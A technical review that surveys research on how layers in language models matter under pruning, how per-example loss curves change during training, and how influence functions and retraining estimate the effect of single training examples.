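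In the healed models, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump where MMLU scores collapsed. The average loss showed damage from the start, when MMLU scores did not, but it gave no sign of the coming collapse. The close match between loss and test scores in normally trained models does not hold for pruned ones.

Any amount of pruning also worsened performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers are important for storing knowledge and deep ones for more complicated calculations.

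### Importance depends on the score

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on the same test, MMLU, in two ways. Under likelihood scoring, the evaluator computes the probability the model gives each possible answer and takes the most probable one as the model's choice, without having the model write anything. Under generation scoring, the model writes a reply and the evaluator extracts the answer from it.

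Only removing the earliest layers seriously hurt performance under two versions of likelihood scoring. Removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops when scoring used generated answers. Someone who used only likelihood scoring could therefore conclude that most of the network was redundant.

Song and colleagues' results do not show that the training loss would be equally insensitive to deep layers. Likelihood scores and the training loss both use the probabilities that the model gives to known text, but the training loss averages −log p over every token, while a likelihood score records only which of a few answers has the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong answers 0.1. If damage cuts all four probabilities to a tenth of their values, the model still gets the question right, but its loss on the answer rises from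 0.92 to 3.22.

Removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B severely reduced its accuracy on GSM8K when the model had to generate its answers, in the worst cases by more than 50 percentage points. Layer 35 is the last layer and layer 6 is fairly early, so the important layers do not form one deep "reasoning" region. On key-value retrieval, where a model has to find the value for a given key, removing one of the first few layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B cut accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing any later layer made almost no difference.

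Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval depends on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. But they scored retrieval by likelihood and the GSM8K reasoning task by generation, so the difference could come partly from the scoring. The MMLU comparison is easier to interpret because only the scoring changed.

Even a score based on probabilities can show that middle layers matter, if the task needs them. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) gave models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked whether the correct digit was the most probable next token. The models did not have to write out any reasoning. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still lowered accuracy substantially, and many of the same removals also hurt performance on GSM8K.

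They also tested whether damaged models failed only because they wrote badly. Removing some layers made models repeat themselves, but the writing remained largely intact near the points where Qwen's and Llama's performance on mathematics and coding dropped most sharply. For example, one pruned model set out a math problem about chickens correctly and then calculated 32 × 6 as 364.

Further training does not easily repair this damage. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama's layers and fine-tuned it on answers from the original model. It regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tests that required generating text. They used a single processor for most of this work and do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

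### The curse of depth

Sun and colleagues (2025) call the weak contribution of later layers in many language models the "curse of depth". The usual explanation is that the Pre-LN design rescales each layer's input to a standard size but adds the layer's output to a running total that isn't rescaled. If the outputs are all about the same size and point in unrelated directions, the total grows as the square root of the number of layers. The fourth output is then half the size of the total after it is added, and the 64th is an eighth. Larger weights in later layers could offset this, but training usually penalizes large weights.

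In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much each later layer's update changed relative to its original size. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network affected later layers much less than skipping one in the first half. When they skipped a second-half layer only for earlier tokens, the calculations for later tokens barely changed, apart from some layers at the very top.

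Yet the later layers were about as important as the earlier ones for predicting the current token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mostly refines the current prediction and does not produce intermediate results for other layers to use. A layer can therefore have little effect on later calculations and still matter for the output, and so for the loss.

Later studies found similar patterns in other models. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports underused depth in Qwen models of different sizes and with different training, but also reports that some of its measures are unstable. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) examined seven families of models trained on protein sequences. In most families, skipping late layers had little effect on later calculations. In ESM3, the layers with the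 weakest effects were mainly the earliest ones.

Sun and colleagues proposed dividing the rescaled input to layer ℓ by √ℓ, so that the running total grows more slowly. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this change did not discernibly improve how models used their depth. Models that started with fewer layers and gained more during training did use their depth better.

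*DepthBench*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), gives the clearest evidence that late layers need not be weak. They trained models of about 400 million parameters with ten designs. Some models were shallow and wide, and others were deep and narrow. Besides Pre-LN, the designs included Full AttnRes, in which each layer receives a weighted mixture of all earlier layers' outputs, and HC, which keeps several running totals and learns how to mix them. The table gives the loss on held-out text. It also gives the share of layer pairs in the last three quarters of the 32-layer models for which skipping the earlier layer changed the later one's update by more than 45%.

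| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Strong effects between late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 | about 1% |
| HC | 2.729 | 2.699 | about 7% |
| Full AttnRes | 2.751 | 2.718 | about 16% |

At a roughly constant parameter count, extra depth made the Pre-LN model slightly worse and the other two better. The weakness of late layers therefore comes from the common Pre-LN design, not from depth itself. Large models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 now use related designs.

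Wang and colleagues also removed single layers and tested the models on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions. HC models gave much the same results as Pre-LN models. The first layer was essential, and removing a later one usually did only modest harm. Removing one layer at a time therefore did not reveal that HC models improved when they were deeper, while Pre-LN models did not.

### Layers that seem to do harm

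*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (Wietrzykowski, 2026) reports that some layers make a model worse. The experiments measured the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of SmolLM2-135M, which has 30 layers. Replacing a layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights raised perplexity by 63,419% for layer 11 but lowered it by 0.6% for layer 17. Adding random noise to layer 17 lowered perplexity from 22.6 to 18.5. Wietrzykowski calls layers 14 and 17 "anti-layers".

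The test text was only ten sentences, so a few tokens that happened to become easier to predict could have produced the improvement. The averaging result for layer 17 is tiny, and averaging layer 14 raised perplexity by 5%. Averaging also differs from removal because it replaces the layer's weights with another set of trained weights. The last layer, which has only one neighbour, was labelled "redundant" because it scored 0.0%, but adding noise to it raised perplexity to 1,289. Wietrzykowski acknowledges that the finding needs testing on other models and more text. It justifies those tests, but it is not yet evidence that large models contain harmful layers.

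### Unfamiliar activations

Resetting or removing a layer can understate its importance if other layers do some of the same work. It also often overstates a layer's importance, because the damaged network has to process activations unlike any in its training.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* explains how setting an activation to zero can make it seem more informative than it is. Suppose an activation is always 10, and the next node subtracts 9 and applies a ReLU, so it normally outputs 1. If a researcher sets the activation to zero, the node outputs 0 and the loss may rise sharply, even though an activation that never changes carries no information about the input. Replacing the activation with its average, which is also 10, would leave the loss unchanged, and the paper uses averages in its own experiments for this reason.

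Resetting whole layers has the same problem. In some of Zhang and colleagues' training set-ups, resetting a layer to its weights after one pass through the data hurt performance more than resetting it to its random starting weights. The layer had presumably learned something in that pass, but the resulting weights worked less well with the rest of the finished network than the random ones did.

Brief retraining can reduce the mismatch. Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers except the last. Without retraining, Llama-2-70B quickly fell to nearly random guessing on MMLU. After a little fine-tuning on ordinary text, it did almost as well as a model from which they had removed layers chosen by angle. They take this as strong evidence that the fine-tuning repaired the mismatch and did not teach the model new knowledge.

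Choosing layers as a group can help when their functions overlap. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) treats layers as players whose contributions depend on one another. When its method shrank LLaMA-2-7B to 5.5 billion parameters, the model averaged 52.3% accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, compared with 50.5% for an earlier selection method.

Retraining also changes what the experiment measures, because the remaining layers can learn to do some of what the removed layers did. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of a pruned Llama on GSM8K's training problems, and its accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. The 0.9% score exaggerates how much of the mathematical ability depended on the removed layers alone, but the 51.5% score doesn't show how much the remaining layers could already do, because it also reflects what they learned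 during fine-tuning.

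## How the loss on individual examples changes during training

To find out which examples a network learned, and when, researchers record the loss on each example repeatedly during training, instead of only the average loss. Each example then has its own loss curve. Resetting and removing layers tests only what the finished network depends on.

### Recording a curve for each example

One way to get these curves is to save checkpoints during training and measure the loss of each on a fixed set of examples. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five language models with 124 million parameters each. The models differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights, and in the order of their training data. The researchers saved 222 checkpoints per model, 100 steps apart at first and 25,000 steps apart by the end,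 and measured the loss of every checkpoint on the same million held-out tokens.

It takes less computation to save the per-example losses from each mini-batch before the program averages them. This gives one loss value per example for each pass through the data.

Researchers can't inspect a million curves individually, so they reduce each one to a few numbers. Chang and colleagues smoothed each curve and calculated its average value over the last quarter of training, how much it fluctuated during that period, and the total of all its rises, which they call forgettability. They also calculated an "age of acquisition", the step at which the curve first falls halfway from the loss of a random guess to its own lowest point. How often a token occurs in the training text accounted for 76% of the variation in this age, with common tokens learned earlier.

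These summaries can be misleading. Chang and colleagues found 122 tokens that had some of the earliest ages of acquisition even though they were very unlikely given the preceding words. For 96% of them, the loss never fell more than 5% below that of a random guess. When a token's loss hardly improves, its halfway point is close to its starting value, so the loss can reach that point almost at once.

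### How sudden drops make a smooth average

Suppose a researcher tracks 60 tokens. The loss on each one stays at 6 until the model learns the token, then drops to 0 in a single step.

| Step | Tokens learned at this step | Tokens not yet learned | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 6 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 1 |

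The average loss at step t is 6/t, a smooth curve that gradually flattens. No single token's loss follows a curve of that shape. The average is smooth only because the loss drops early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* tested whether real loss curves arise in this way. It fitted an S-shaped drop to the loss curve of each token i:

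ℓ_i(t) ≈ c_i + Δ_i × [1 − σ(λ_i(t − τ_i))]

Here σ is the sigmoid, c_i is the loss after the drop, Δ_i is the size of the drop, λ_i is its steepness and τ_i is the "learning time" at its centre. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, early and late drops had much the same shape. One standard drop and the number of tokens with each learning time were enough to closely reproduce the slope of the overall loss curve. The same was true for other amounts of data and other model sizes, up to 6 billion parameters.

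The learning times were also useful for choosing data. The paper gave more weight to texts whose tokens dropped in loss during a chosen stretch of training, and the loss on held-out text then fell 11% faster. Kangaslahti and colleagues, who developed POLCA, argue that breakthroughs are frequent throughout training but that a single loss number doesn't show them.

An S-shaped fit allows only one main change per token, so it can't describe tokens that a model learns, forgets and learns again. Chang and colleagues looked at 269 tokens with low losses at the end of training but high forgettability, and found that for 92% of them the loss had risen suddenly at some point and later recovered. The loss on one token can also rise as the model improves, because a model with a better idea of which words are likely may give a lower probability to the unusual word that came next.

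### Forgetting events

Image classifiers also come to misclassify training images they had classified correctly. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) checked whether the network classified each training image correctly each time it appeared in a mini-batch. They define a forgetting event as a change from right to wrong between consecutive checks. An image with the record wrong, right, right, wrong, right has one forgetting event. An image is "unforgettable" if the network learns it and never gets it wrong again. The counts are lower limits, because the network may forget and relearn an image between two checks.

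With all five seeds, 91.7% of the MNIST digits were unforgettable, compared with only 31.3% of the CIFAR10 photographs. The unforgettable photographs tended to be obvious, such as a plane in a clear sky, while the most forgotten ones had unusual features. To see how much forgetting happens by chance, Toneva and colleagues also updated the network with shuffled gradients. These random updates caused at most two forgetting events per image, and usually fewer than one.

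They then removed the photographs that the network had forgotten least often from CIFAR10 and retrained it from scratch. With 30% of the photographs removed, the network did about as well on test images as before, and removing 35% lowered test accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed photographs at random instead. On MNIST, they could remove up to 80% of the digits without much loss of accuracy.

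A frequently forgotten image can be either a useful hard example or a mistake in the data. When Toneva and colleagues removed 5,000 images at a time, removing more frequently forgotten ones generally did more harm. But the trend reversed for the most forgotten images, some of which may have been outliers or had wrong labels. In a separate test, they changed 20% of the labels at random. The mislabelled images were among the most forgotten, and none was unforgettable.

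### Confidence and variability

Forgetting events record only whether an answer was right. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, instead used the probability p_e that the model gives to the correct label after each pass e through the data. With E passes, they calculate two scores for each example:

confidence: μ = (1/E) Σ p_e

variability: s = √[(1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)²]

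"Dataset Cartography" plots every training example on a "data map" by its confidence and variability, which are the mean and standard deviation, across epochs, of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. An example with probabilities (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) over four epochs has a confidence of 0.9 and a variability of 0, which makes it "easy to learn". One with (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is "hard to learn". One with (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9) has a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.4, and is "ambiguous".

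The scores ignore the order of the probabilities. An example with (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9) gets the same scores as the ambiguous one, although the model learned it once and didn't forget it. If there are two possible labels, counting forgetting events distinguishes the two examples, because the ambiguous example has one such event and the other has none.

Swayamdipta and colleagues used the scores to select WinoGrande examples for training the language model RoBERTa-large. Each WinoGrande example is a sentence with a blank and two possible fillers. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy on WinoGrande and on WSC, a similar test that other researchers wrote independently.

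| Training data | WinoGrande | WSC |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Third chosen by forgetting events | 75.5 | 84.8 |
| Third with the lowest confidence | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Third with the highest variability | 78.7 | 87.6 |

Training on the most variable third of the examples worked nearly as well as training on all of them for WinoGrande, and better for WSC. Selecting examples by forgetting events worked less well, and on WSC it did slightly worse than random selection. But finding the most variable third requires a complete training run on all the data, so the method saves no time on the first model.

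Easy examples were also useful. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained the model on only the most variable 17% of the examples, it did no better than guessing. It learned when they replaced a tenth of that subset with easy examples.

The researchers also used low confidence to look for wrong labels. They flipped 1% of the labels, trained a simple classifier to recognise the flipped examples from the model's confidence on each one, then applied it to the original data. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the existing labels, and judged 67% of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. On SNLI, a larger dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%. Low confidence is therefore useful for choosing examples for people to check, though removing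 the flagged ones from WinoGrande made little difference to the retrained model.

### Gains on some examples cancel losses on others

A language model's loss falls quickly early in training, and then the decline abruptly slows. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* studied this slowdown in models with 14 to 472 million parameters. On logarithmic axes, each loss curve looks like two straight lines, a steep one and then a shallow one, which meet at around step 5,000. The OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters have similar curves.

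The average could slow down because the loss on each token changes less, or because the changes increasingly cancel. To separate these causes, the paper measures interference between tokens:

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓ_i| / Σ |Δℓ_i|

Here Δℓ_i is the change in token i's loss between two checkpoints. D is 0 if all the losses move in the same direction and 1 if the rises and falls cancel completely. Suppose the losses on four tokens change by −0.6, −0.5, +0.4 and +0.5. The changes add up to −0.2, but their sizes add up to 2, so D is 0.9. A typical token's loss has changed by 0.5, while the average loss has fallen by only 0.05.

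If M is the average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, then the change in the average loss is

|ΔL| = M × (1 − D)

During the slowdown, M fell from about 0.75 to 0.5, which by itself would make progress 1.5 times slower. D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, so 1 − D fell from 0.5 to 0.05, which makes progress ten times slower. The losses on individual tokens were still changing considerably, but increases on some tokens cancelled almost all of the decreases on others. The paper calls this zero-sum learning. It compares each checkpoint with one at twice as many steps, and over shorter intervals the cancellation was even stronger.

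The formula for |ΔL| is true by definition, so it can divide the slowdown between the two causes but can't explain why the changes cancel. According to the paper, they cancel because the gradients of different tokens come to oppose one another, so a step that lowers the loss on some tokens raises it on others. The paper calculated the same interference score for gradients, one parameter at a time, using a proxy that takes less compute than finding every token's gradient. The score was high from the start and peaked around the time of the slowdown. At that level, a small increase has a large effect, since going from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the remaining sum ten times smaller if the individual gradients stay the same size.

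Another possible explanation, that the updates overshoot the low point of some tokens' loss, looks unlikely because the loss surface became flatter along the direction of the updates. After the slowdown, each token's change in loss was also close to what its slope predicted.

The slowdown affects larger models less. After the slowdown, the loss at step T is approximately L_d × (t_d/T)^r, where t_d and L_d are the step and the loss at which the slowdown occurs, and r is the rate of improvement afterwards. The fourth column of the table below is calculated from r.

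| Model | Loss at the slowdown | r | Fall in loss when steps double | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 4.05 | 0.013 | 0.9% | 3.88 |
| 144 million | 3.25 | 0.023 | 1.6% | 2.99 |
| 472 million | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.4% | 2.80 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 2.64 | 0.053 | 3.6% | 2.03 |

Zero-sum learning helps explain why larger models improved faster after the slowdown, when the changes in their token losses cancelled less. It doesn't explain why they reach a lower loss before the slowdown, since most of that advantage was already there at step 32. The gradients also opposed one another more, on average, in larger models, which complicates the explanation. The paper suggests that a larger model still has more parameters on which the tokens' gradients roughly agree, and so more ways to lower the loss on many tokens at once. It proposes reducing the opposition directly, to get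 some of the benefits of size without a bigger model, but leaves this to future work.

In the stepwise token learning account, the loss curve flattens because fewer tokens are left to learn as training continues, while in the zero-sum learning account, the loss on many tokens keeps changing but the changes cancel out. Both can be true of the same run, because an S-shaped curve fitted to a whole run smooths over many of the ups and downs that D measures.

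### Examples with opposing signals

In image networks, we can sometimes see what the opposing examples have in common. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR10 and tracked its loss on every training image. At a given step, they picked out the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most and grouped them by eye.

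During training, the losses on two groups of examples can move in opposite directions. In one such pair, the first group was images of planes against the sky and the second was images of other things against the sky. A blue background is good evidence for a plane, so the network learns early to rely on it. A training step that strengthens the link between sky and planes lowers the loss on the first group and raises it on the second, and the next step may do the reverse. These swings grow until the average loss jumps. Before that, they hardly show in the average because the two groups are a small part of the data. Text has similar pairs, such as passages where a colon comes before "the" and passages where it comes before a line break.

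To test this account, Rosenfeld and Risteski gave the network a plain block of sky colour at each step of training. Its predictions for the block swung towards "plane" and back, as expected. The groups are less objective because the researchers chose them by eye, but they also published the unsorted images.

The swings were largest for a few outliers, but smaller ones occurred across the whole dataset. At every step, the loss rose on about half of the training images. Similarly, Lan and colleagues found that only slightly more than half of the parameters helped lower the loss at a typical step.

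The opposing groups resemble zero-sum learning but probably don't fully explain it. Rosenfeld and Risteski link the swings to a loss surface that gets steeper during training, while the language models' loss surface got flatter during the slowdown. Lowering the loss on some tokens can apparently raise it on others without the overshooting that makes the loss on the image groups swing.

### Learning which verb to use

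An average over a test can hide opposite changes in the same way. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, studied how language models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the athlete knows" and "the athletes know". They used the PolyPythia models, which were trained with ten different seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters (*PolyPythias*, 2025). At each checkpoint, they counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

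They separated the sentences by whether the subject was singular or plural and whether another noun came between the subject and the verb. In "the athletes near the bike know", the subject is plural but the noun nearest the verb is singular. Psychologists call such a noun an attractor because people also tend to make the verb agree with it by mistake.

The models went through three phases. At first, they predicted "is" almost every time because it was the more common verb form in the training text, occurring about 2.1 billion times compared with 0.8 billion for "are". Between about steps 128 and 512, they began to match the verb to the noun just before it. After that, they improved on all the sentences. The table shows what a model would get right if it followed each rule perfectly.

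| Sentence | Choose the common form | Match the nearest noun | Match the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete is | right | right | right |
| The athletes are | wrong | right | right |
| The athlete near the bike is | right | right | right |
| The athlete near the bikes is | right | wrong | right |
| The athletes near the bikes are | wrong | right | right |
| The athletes near the bike are | wrong | wrong | right |
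| Average | 50% | 67% | 100% |

In this idealised case, the average rises from 50% to 67% while accuracy on one kind of sentence falls from 100% to zero. The real changes followed the same pattern but were less complete. For verbs such as "know", whose plural form is more common, the roles of singular and plural were reversed. The average over all sentences hardly improved, and sometimes fell, until between steps 256 and 512. By then, the results on the separate groups had already changed sharply.

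Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models first learn how common single words are, then which words follow which, then longer patterns. Chang and colleagues had found this order in their own models, whose predictions most resembled single-word frequencies at about step 1,000 and only later resembled statistics for pairs and longer sequences. The same phases came later for verbs that the models split into two tokens. This is consistent with the suggested order, because to predict the ending of such a verb, a model has to use the noun that comes before the verb's first part.

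Michaelov and Arnett call the study exploratory, and it covers only one rule of English grammar. The phases also varied somewhat between seeds and were less stable in the smaller models. For two-token verbs, the result depends on the scoring method. When Michaelov and Arnett averaged the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them, the models gave the singular form the higher score in every case after the early stages of training.

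*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) describes a clearer case of a model getting worse at one task while its average loss improves. The model has to complete sentences like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. At step 2,000, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 32% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

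Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the problem to certain attention heads, the units that carry information between positions in the text. Some heads had already begun to copy the repeated name, but the head that later suppresses it had not yet started to do so. When they replaced the copying heads' outputs with average values, the model's output shifted towards the right name.

### Noise and repeated runs

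The loss curve for a single example is noisy, and a sudden drop might be due to chance in the starting weights or the last few mini-batches. One way to check is to train again with other seeds. Chang and colleagues compared the curves from their five runs and found that a token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. The correlation between runs was 0.98 for a token's final loss, 0.84 for its age of acquisition and 0.79 for its forgettability.

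The 99.93% figure still leaves 700 tokens in a million with closer curves. The comparison also includes the height of the curves, so two curves can be close even if their drops come at different times, because a token that is hard to predict in one run will usually be hard in the next. But many of the peaks and dips also recurred across runs, and *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* found that the loss on the same tokens dropped at similar times in three runs. Each of Chang and colleagues' runs used the data in a different order, so the most recent mini-batches cannot explain a drop that all the runs share. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others.

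Results for groups of examples can be very consistent across training runs. Dahiya and Blondin tested nine more PolyPythia runs, and accuracy on the name task fell below chance in every one. The lowest accuracy in each run averaged 27.7%. *PolyPythias* reports that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

Scores for single examples are less dependable, even when the scores correlate strongly between runs. Toneva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the forgetting counts of different runs, but a correlation that strong still allows many individual images to change rank. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained a small ResNet 40 times on CIFAR10. They averaged each score over five runs, used it to split the 50,000 images into an easier and a harder half, and repeated this with five other runs. Between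 5% and 20% of the images moved to the other half, depending on the score. Scores generally varied most for the harder images. Kwok and colleagues therefore warn against using a few runs to decide whether a particular image is mislabelled.

They also found that the scores mostly measure the same thing. A single common factor accounted for about 85% of the variation among them, so an example's average loss over training can often replace a more elaborate score. Some of the remaining differences come from the network's design. For most of the scores, the values on eight well-chosen images were enough to tell a ResNet from VGG, another image network, so a score computed with one design may not apply to another.

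Sampling adds further noise when a model writes its answers. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, engineers often estimate a problem's difficulty from how many of the model's attempts succeed, and use this to choose what to train on. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, tested such difficulty labels on 1,023 problems, calling a problem difficult if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. They measured the overlap between two sets of difficult problems by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either.

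With 32 attempts per problem, Chakma and colleagues found an overlap of 0.751 between models trained with different seeds. When they tested one unchanged model twice, the overlap was still only 0.798, so about 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds arose without any difference in training. They estimate that an overlap of 0.9 would take 242 attempts per problem, while 8 to 16 attempts gave 0.63 to 0.73. The model also improved on the difficult problems that earlier work had called "unlearnable", at roughly a third of the rate for problems labelled learnable.

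## Estimating what one training example did to the finished model

The loss curve of a training example shows when the network learned that example, but not what else the network learned from it. To find that out, a researcher can remove the example from the training data, retrain the network and compare the results. This is leave-one-out retraining. It measures the influence of a training example z on the loss for a test example:

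influence = L(z_test, θ₋z) − L(z_test, θ)

Here L is the per-example loss, θ is the parameters after training on all the data, and θ₋z is the parameters after training without z. A positive value means that including z in training lowered the loss on the test example.

The comparison is simple but takes a lot of computation. Measuring the effect of each of 50,000 training examples requires more than one retrained network per example, because random starting weights and a random data order also change the result. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimates that measuring all 50,000 effects directly, with a standard deviation below 0.1, would take millions of training runs.

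### The influence-function shortcut

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimate, without retraining the model, the effect of removing a training example. They adapt a method from statistics to calculate the effect of giving the example slightly more or less weight in the average loss, then extrapolate to removing it entirely.

Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ). The gradient of R is zero at that minimum. If example z had a small extra weight ε, training would minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead, and the minimum would shift by a small amount Δ.

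Finding Δ requires the Hessian, H, a table that shows how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The entry in row j and column k is the change in the slope for parameter j per unit increase in parameter k. Moving the parameters by Δ therefore changes the gradient of R from zero to about HΔ. At the new minimum, the gradients of R and of the extra term must cancel:

HΔ + ε[∇L(z) + H_zΔ] ≈ 0

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H_z is the Hessian of that loss alone. Solving for Δ gives

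Δ ≈ −ε(H + εH_z)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If ε is tiny, εH_z is negligible next to H, and the influence function leaves it out. Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, so the parameters should move by

Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Multiplying this movement by the slope of the test loss gives the estimated influence:

influence ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

An example with a large gradient tends to have a large influence. Its influence also depends on the inverse Hessian, because the parameters move furthest in directions that hardly affect the loss on the other examples.

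### Removing 10 from four numbers

The simplest model has one parameter, θ, and always predicts θ. With the training data 1, 2, 3 and 10 and a loss of ½(θ − x)² on each number x, the best fit is the mean, 4. Without the 10, the best fit is 2.

The influence function uses the slope of the loss on 10 at the current fit, which is 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative is 1 for every number, so H = 1. The estimated movement is ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, which gives a predicted new fit of 2.5, compared with the actual value of 2.

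The gap comes from dropping the term εH_z. The number 10 supplies a quarter of the curvature, so removing it leaves ¾ of H. If we keep the term, the movement is ¼ × (1 ÷ ¾) × (−6) = −2, which is correct. We can also see the gap by giving 10 a weight w and the other numbers a weight of 1, which makes the best fit (6 + 10w)/(3 + w). The influence function uses the rate at w = 1, where the fit falls by 1.5 per unit of weight, for the whole removal, but the actual rate rises to 2.67 by the time w reaches 0.

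When one number is removed from a mean of n numbers, the estimated change in the mean is (n − 1)/n of the true change, so the error would be negligible with 60,000 numbers. The error can be larger for a network trained on that many examples, because a single unusual example may supply most of the loss's curvature in some direction.

Estimating the change in a test loss adds another error. If the test number is 2, removing 10 from the training data lowers the test loss from 2 to 0. The formula predicts a fall of 3, which is impossible because the loss cannot go below 0. The error arises because the formula assumes the slope of the test loss stays the same as the fit moves.

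### What influence functions revealed

Alasmary's digit network has 2,778 parameters, so its Hessian has about 7.7 million entries, and that number grows with the square of the parameter count. Koh and Liang avoid building the full matrix. Multiplying a Hessian by a list of numbers takes about as much work as computing a gradient, and repeated multiplications approximate H⁻¹∇L(z_test). They do this once for each test example, then combine the result with the gradient of every training example.

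For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining. For a small image network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between the two was 0.86 across the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence. Retraining for this network started from its finished parameters, not from new random ones.

In one test, researchers removed 20 of the 24 children from a set of diabetic patients, leaving four, three of whom had returned to hospital. They then trained a linear model on the remaining patients to predict who would return, and it misclassified many children in the test data. When the researchers calculated how much each training patient had influenced one of these errors, the four children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The model's weights did not make the problem obvious, since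 14 of its 127 input features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child.

Koh and Liang also gave a tenth of the emails in a spam dataset the wrong label. To find the mislabeled emails, they ranked the emails by each one's estimated influence on the model's loss on that same email. Checking emails in this order repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss first.

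### Memorisation measured by retraining

Feldman and Zhang reduced the cost of actual retraining by using each network to measure every example. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data. For any training example, about 70% of the networks had used it and 30% had not. Its memorisation score is

mem(z) = (share of networks trained with z that classify z correctly) − (share of networks trained without z that do)

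If 95% of the networks trained on a picture get it right and 20% of the others do, the picture's score is the difference, 0.75. Its influence on a test image is the same difference between the two groups, measured on the test image. These measurements don't require a Hessian or any assumption about the shape of the loss, but they required 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet.

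About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. Some memorised images were mislabelled or ambiguous, but others were unusual pictures that helped the network classify similar test images.

On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 0.15. The pairs involved 888 test images, and 774 of these had only one such training image. Removing all the training images in the pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. This accounted for nearly all of the drop on the whole test set, from 76.1% to 73.5%. Increases above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, but more than 80% of the increases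 were smaller.

To save time, they also tried retraining only the output layer, on features from a network trained on all the images. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The hidden layers had already placed the memorised images near others of the same class, so a new output layer could classify them without having trained on them. Most of the memorisation was therefore in the hidden layers, and retraining only the output layer without an example does not detect it.

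### Shapley values and datamodels

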